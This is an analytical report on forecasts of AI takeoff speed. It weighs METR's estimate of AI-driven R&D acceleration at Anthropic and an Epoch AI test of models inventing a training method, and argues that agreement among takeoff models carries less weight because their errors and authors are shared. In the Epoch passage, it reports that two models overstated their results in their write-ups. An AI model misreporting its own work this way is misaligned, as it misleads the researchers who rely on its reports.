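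METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In November 2026, a pseudonymous blogger offered a rival explanation for the speedup in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

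Assumptions about compute growth may also separate fast from slow estimates. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. Quadrupling both makes progress four times as fast, while quadrupling labour alone makes it 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also give them more compute. Accounting for this added compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

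All three explanations concern the multiplier today, which affects when takeoff starts and how fast it is at first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on the ratio between doublings. Several estimates of the multiplier, made in the same way over a year or two, could reveal that ratio, but a single estimate can't. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so these estimates may become harder to make.

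### Algorithms against compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to new capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time.

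Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each supplied half of recent AI progress. With median inputs, their model fits 4.4 years of progress into the first year. If software had supplied 80%, it would fit about seven.

Kaplan's figures might also mean that software is closer to its limits. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of those limits assumes that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations. If 10^27 were enough, AI would already be ten times closer to the efficiency of human learning, leaving one order of magnitude less room for software to improve.

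Kaplan's account doesn't settle the elasticity of substitution. Anthropic's researchers may have found better algorithms by running more experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The importance of algorithms in past progress therefore doesn't show that progress would continue at the same pace without new chips.

### A test of AI doing AI research

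Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a new training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave models a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen, and let them run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The human solution, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

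The test measures something close to research taste, because the models had to choose a direction as well as write the code. The results suggest that in October 2026 these models were well short of a superhuman AI researcher, the starting point for the shortest durations. The test is also harder than the tasks with checkable answers on which Opus 5 matched human experts. But it covers only one invention and two models, both of which already have stronger successors. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

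The length of takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends mostly on the taste slope, which is a rate of improvement, so a low score at one date doesn't imply a slow takeoff. To estimate that rate from this kind of test, Epoch AI would need to score successive models on inventions none of them had seen. The test also gave each model a fixed budget for experiments, so it can't show how much more a thousand copies sharing the same chips would have found.

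## Whether agreement among the models is independent evidence

It is tempting to conclude that a fast takeoff is likely because several models point the same way. Written out, the argument is:

1. Several models give short durations from automated AI research to superintelligence.
2. If the true duration were long, the models would be unlikely to agree on a short one.
3. Their agreement is therefore evidence for a fast takeoff.

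The first premise is only partly true, because the central estimates range from about half a year to several years or more. A takeoff of under a year is a serious possibility in all the models but likely in only some of them. The second premise holds only if the models would make different mistakes.

### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose each of five models has a 90% chance of giving a short duration if takeoff will be fast, and a 30% chance if it will be slow. A short duration from one model then triples the odds of a fast takeoff. If the models' errors are independent, short durations from all five multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243. Someone who started at even odds would then be 99.6% confident of a fast takeoff.

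Now suppose the models share an assumption. If takeoff will be slow, there is a 20% chance that this assumption is wrong and makes all five models give short durations. Otherwise, each model has a 12.5% chance of making its own mistake. Each is still wrong 30% of the time, but all five are wrong together in 20% of cases instead of 0.24%. Their agreement now multiplies the odds by only about 3, which raises a probability of 50% to only 75%, so it is no stronger evidence than the result of a single model.

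A similar calculation works for numerical estimates such as durations. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. When n estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ (rho), that smaller number is

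effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) attributes the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. The formula comes from splitting each estimate's error into a part that all the estimates share, with variance ρ, and a part of its own, with variance 1−ρ. Averaging n estimates divides the variance of the separate parts by n but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average therefore has a variance of ρ + (1−ρ)/n, and the effective number is 1 divided by that variance.

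Five models with errors correlated at 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent models (5/4.2). Averaging them reduces the typical error by 8%, compared with 55% for five independent models.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 5 models | Effective number, 10 models | Limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
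| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shared errors are also hard to notice, because they move all the estimates in the same direction. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the error variance appears as disagreement between models. In that case, if the errors specific to each model typically put its estimated duration off by a factor of two, its total error is typically a factor of nearly five.

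*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) says that forecasters might make correlated errors because they use the same information or similar methods. Both reasons apply to the takeoff models.

### Who built the models

Five estimates cover the period from automated AI research to superintelligence. Lifland co-wrote or supplied three of them, and Davidson wrote or co-wrote the other two.

Even the AI 2027 forecast, which has two authors, is closer to one person's estimate than to two independent ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the inputs because they didn't have time for both of them to estimate every one. They also compared their high estimate of the returns to software research with Davidson's, and were somewhat reassured that it was "not wildly off".

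The modellers have worked together and read one another's drafts for years. Jaime Sevilla, Edu Roldán and others at Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's first model, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave feedback on the report, according to Open Philanthropy. Sevilla and Roldán later worked on GATE. Epoch AI credits Erdil with starting that project and Besiroglu with coordinating it, and thanks Kokotajlo and Greenblatt for their comments. Lifland and Greenblatt then reviewed Davidson and Houlden's paper. Besiroglu wrote code for one of the paper's estimates of the limits of software, and Kokotajlo helped with a diagram of it.

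Feedback is the weakest of these links, since a reviewer may catch an error instead of passing one on. Greenblatt's comments on GATE were mostly objections. But people who know one another's numbers before choosing their own are likely to choose more similar numbers than people who don't.

There is probably a selection effect too. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is far-fetched has little reason to model one. The economists who are most sceptical of rapid change have modelled economic output without defining a threshold for superintelligence, so their doubts don't appear as long takeoff durations in any comparison.

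### Shared data and assumptions

| Shared input | Models that use it | What an error in it would distort |
|---|---|---|
| Five interviews with AI researchers in March 2024 | AI 2027 forecast; Davidson and Houlden | How fast research goes once AI takes it over |
| The assumption that software supplied half of recent AI progress | AI 2027 forecast; Davidson and Houlden | The conversion between overall progress and software progress |
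| Estimates of software progress that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 | Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden | Whether progress accelerates |
| Jones's research law | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model; GATE; AI Futures Model; Davidson and Houlden | How much a larger or better research workforce speeds up progress |
| A training requirement for AGI that draws on comparisons with the brain | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model; GATE | When AI can do every task |

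The interviews are a small sample that may over-represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks, and Forethought describes the group's views as most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress over the next decade.

Davidson and Houlden list five methods that produce a number for the initial speed-up. Two use these interviews and two more come from the AI 2027 forecast, so only one, a simple economic calculation, is their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland also used the interviews for one of the two methods behind their multiplier of 25. Both teams doubled the average answer from 5 to 10 because they assumed software had supplied half of recent progress. If they had assumed 80%, both would have arrived at about 6.

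An error in the interviews would probably affect the AI 2027 forecast more than Davidson and Houlden's estimate. Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of 8, which is lower than both figures they took from the interviews and lower than the 15 they calculated without the interviews.

Forethought acknowledges that its two papers on the software intelligence explosion "draw heavily" on the estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden start their long series of adjustments to r from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, so a mistake in that figure would carry through every later step.

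Takeoff models apply the research law beyond the range of any of these data. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that Jones devised the law for a whole economy, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Takeoff models apply it to a research workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law also sets no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With infinitely many researchers, it would allow infinite software progress in five minutes, before anyone could finish an experiment.

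If the law overstates what a huge AI workforce can do, the models that use it will tend to predict too fast a transition. The AI Futures Model is partly protected from this error because scarce compute limits the benefit of extra coders, but that limit doesn't apply to research taste. The AI 2027 forecast uses only part of the law, taking from Davidson the rule that each doubling of cumulative research improves AI by a constant factor.

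These models also treat algorithmic progress as if it were extra computing power, and leave out the supply of training data as a separate input. In AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland guessed that modelling data would make AI milestones arrive a bit later. Other shared assumptions probably have the opposite effect. The AI 2027 forecast and Davidson and Houlden's model both hold hardware fixed, which makes their predicted takeoff longer. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to trust the models' average less, but not by themselves a reason to expect a slower takeoff.

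### When a shared result is worth trusting

Philosophers of science use the term "robustness analysis" for the search for results that hold across different models. The biologist Richard Levins defended it in 1966 in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The lies are the false simplifications that any workable model of an ecosystem contains. A result may depend on one of them, so Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share.

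Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models shows a result is true if we know that at least one of the models is true, since anything that follows from all of them must be true. But we rarely know that. If all the models may be false, their agreement might come from something they have in common rather than from the result being true.

Michael Weisberg's 2006 paper *Robustness Analysis* gave the method a more modest role. In his example, many different models predict that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave prey making up a larger share of the animals. The models agree because they share a core structure, in which predators must eat prey to multiply and prey die mainly because predators eat them. For Weisberg, the analysis establishes that if a real ecosystem has this structure and nothing else interferes, the result will follow. Biologists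 still have to find out whether a particular ecosystem has that structure.

The takeoff models support the same kind of conditional claim. If AI can do all AI research, and extra research effort stays roughly as productive as it has been, software will improve several times faster than it does now. This follows whether AI increases the number of researchers, as in Davidson's work, or improves their decisions, as in the AI Futures Model, but not in GATE, which has no direct link from better AI to faster research.

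Agreement among the models can't show whether research effort will keep producing gains, because the models assume an answer. Getting from faster software progress to superintelligence within a year also requires assuming a rule for how skill grows beyond the human range.

Climate scientists have studied the same problem with better data. In *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011), David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models resembled one another closely if they came from the same institution, shared an atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. In the same year, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 models in simulating twentieth-century climate and calculated that the 24 were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent models. The similarities extended across all the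 models, including those from different centres.

In the formula above, an average correlation of only about 0.09 is enough to make 24 models equivalent to eight independent ones. The same correlation would still leave five takeoff models equivalent to 3.7. The takeoff models' errors are probably more correlated than that, because so few people built the models and some use the same interviews. Climate scientists can check their models against a century of weather records, but there has been no takeoff to check these forecasts against, so nobody can measure the correlation and the figure of 0.8 is an illustration.

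### Three methods for one date

In August 2026, the forecasters at AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, and got similar answers. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently" and called the agreement "some reason to be somewhat more confident" in the predictions.

One method extrapolates the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Another extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. At that rate, the gain would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. The remaining method links AI capability to the leading AI company's revenue, and the forecasters guess how much revenue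 the company would have when it reached the milestone.

The three methods in the full model are only partly independent. Each method sets the same input, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The same simulation then converts that input into a date, using the same forecasts of compute and staff and the same research law. The data also overlap, since the estimates of uplift draw on surveys of Anthropic's employees and the estimates of revenue growth draw on Anthropic's sales.

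The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods, often with a lot of freedom. Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model, implied that the gain from AI was doubling about every three and a half months, which would put the milestone 15 months away instead of 21. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower, so his estimate wasn't fully independent of theirs.

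The forecasters made a similar judgement about revenue. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they assumed five- to sevenfold growth because they expected a slowdown. If the milestone required a hundredfold increase, reaching it would take two years at tenfold growth and almost three at fivefold. Choices that change a forecast by this much could easily make two methods agree or disagree.

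AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified uplift model when he set his values for uplift.

Halstead was less reassured than Kokotajlo and thought the combined model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from almost 90% to 80% by January 2035.

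By November, METR's report on Anthropic implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the August model. METR's estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, all three methods probably put the milestone too late, as one would expect if they shared an error.

The three methods agree about when takeoff will start. Whichever method sets the date of the Automated Coder, the same equations determine how long it takes to get from there to superintelligence, so the three methods amount to one model of the length of takeoff.

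### What the agreement does rule out

Agreement between related models is still some evidence, because it makes an error in just one of them less likely to explain the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland's first forecast relied on guesses about how long human researchers would need. Their later model simulates research taste instead, and Davidson and Houlden count doublings of software. Both approaches still give about a one-in-five chance or more of a takeoff as fast as the first forecast's median, so mistaken guesses about human researchers can't be the only reason that short takeoffs appear in this literature.

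The modellers have also changed their results when they found mistakes, including in directions they hadn't expected. The model that originally dated the superhuman coder for *AI 2027* assumed, without its developers noticing, that software doesn't get harder to improve. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. AI Futures Project corrected both in December 2025. The corrections and a change to how the model treated partial automation made the predicted date about two years later. Kokotajlo wrote that the new model's later dates clashed with his intuition, and that he mostly went with the model.

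The AI Futures Project estimated a slower takeoff when it replaced its model, and again when it added training time. Davidson also lowered his estimate of the returns to software research. People looking only for support for a fast takeoff would have had little reason to make these changes.

New measurements, by contrast, have tended to shorten the forecasts. Early results on AI's research taste led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast it improves, and METR's report brought the expected dates forward. So far, the modellers have mostly found that their equations made progress too fast, while AI has recently progressed faster than they expected. Neither pattern gives much support to the idea that the remaining errors all lie in the same direction.

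Still, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast mainly explained reasoning its authors had already done, so it was not a fresh test of their expectations. Lifland said on AXRP that they finished it late in the project, when changing the scenario's takeoff speed would have taken a lot of work. The forecast did inform the spacing of the milestones. They don't seem to have forced it to match the scenario, since its median for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario.

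The nearest thing to an outside check came from the company FutureSearch, which provided what *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues) calls independent forecasting. Four of its forecasters expected the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher to take 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in the main forecast. Three of them estimated a year for the next step, which was also longer than the main forecast. There were very few forecasters and they used the same milestones, but their estimates were two to three times as long.

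### What an independent estimate would need

By the formula, adding a sixth model to five with errors correlated at 0.8 raises the effective number from 1.19 to 1.20 if the sixth model's errors are equally correlated with the others. If the sixth model is equally accurate but its errors are uncorrelated with theirs, the effective number rises to 2.19. The independent model would then get 46% of the weight in the best average of all six.

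To come close to that, a new team would have to estimate the time from automated AI research to superintelligence without starting from the existing models. The team would ideally include people who expect a slow takeoff. They would choose and publish their method and inputs before seeing the result. If they interviewed researchers, they would select them at random rather than ask people they already knew. They would also need a different account of how research turns into progress, because a team that used the same law and the same history of algorithms could repeat the old errors.

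New data would help more than another simulation. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing statistics. They suggest experiments that give researchers different amounts of compute, measure how much software progress comes from better data, and test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The results would be evidence about whether software can keep improving without new chips, and they wouldn't depend on anyone's guess about the answer.

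A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The commenter preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty with unfamiliar problems, and to track how fast those obstacles are shrinking. This approach would be more independent because it requires no estimate of r, but it would provide more evidence about when AI can take over research than about what happens afterwards.

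Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question either. Researchers might still interpret the results with a flawed model, and the most informative tests are expensive. Testing whether an algorithm works at the scale of the largest AI systems requires a training run of that size, and few organisations have enough compute for one.
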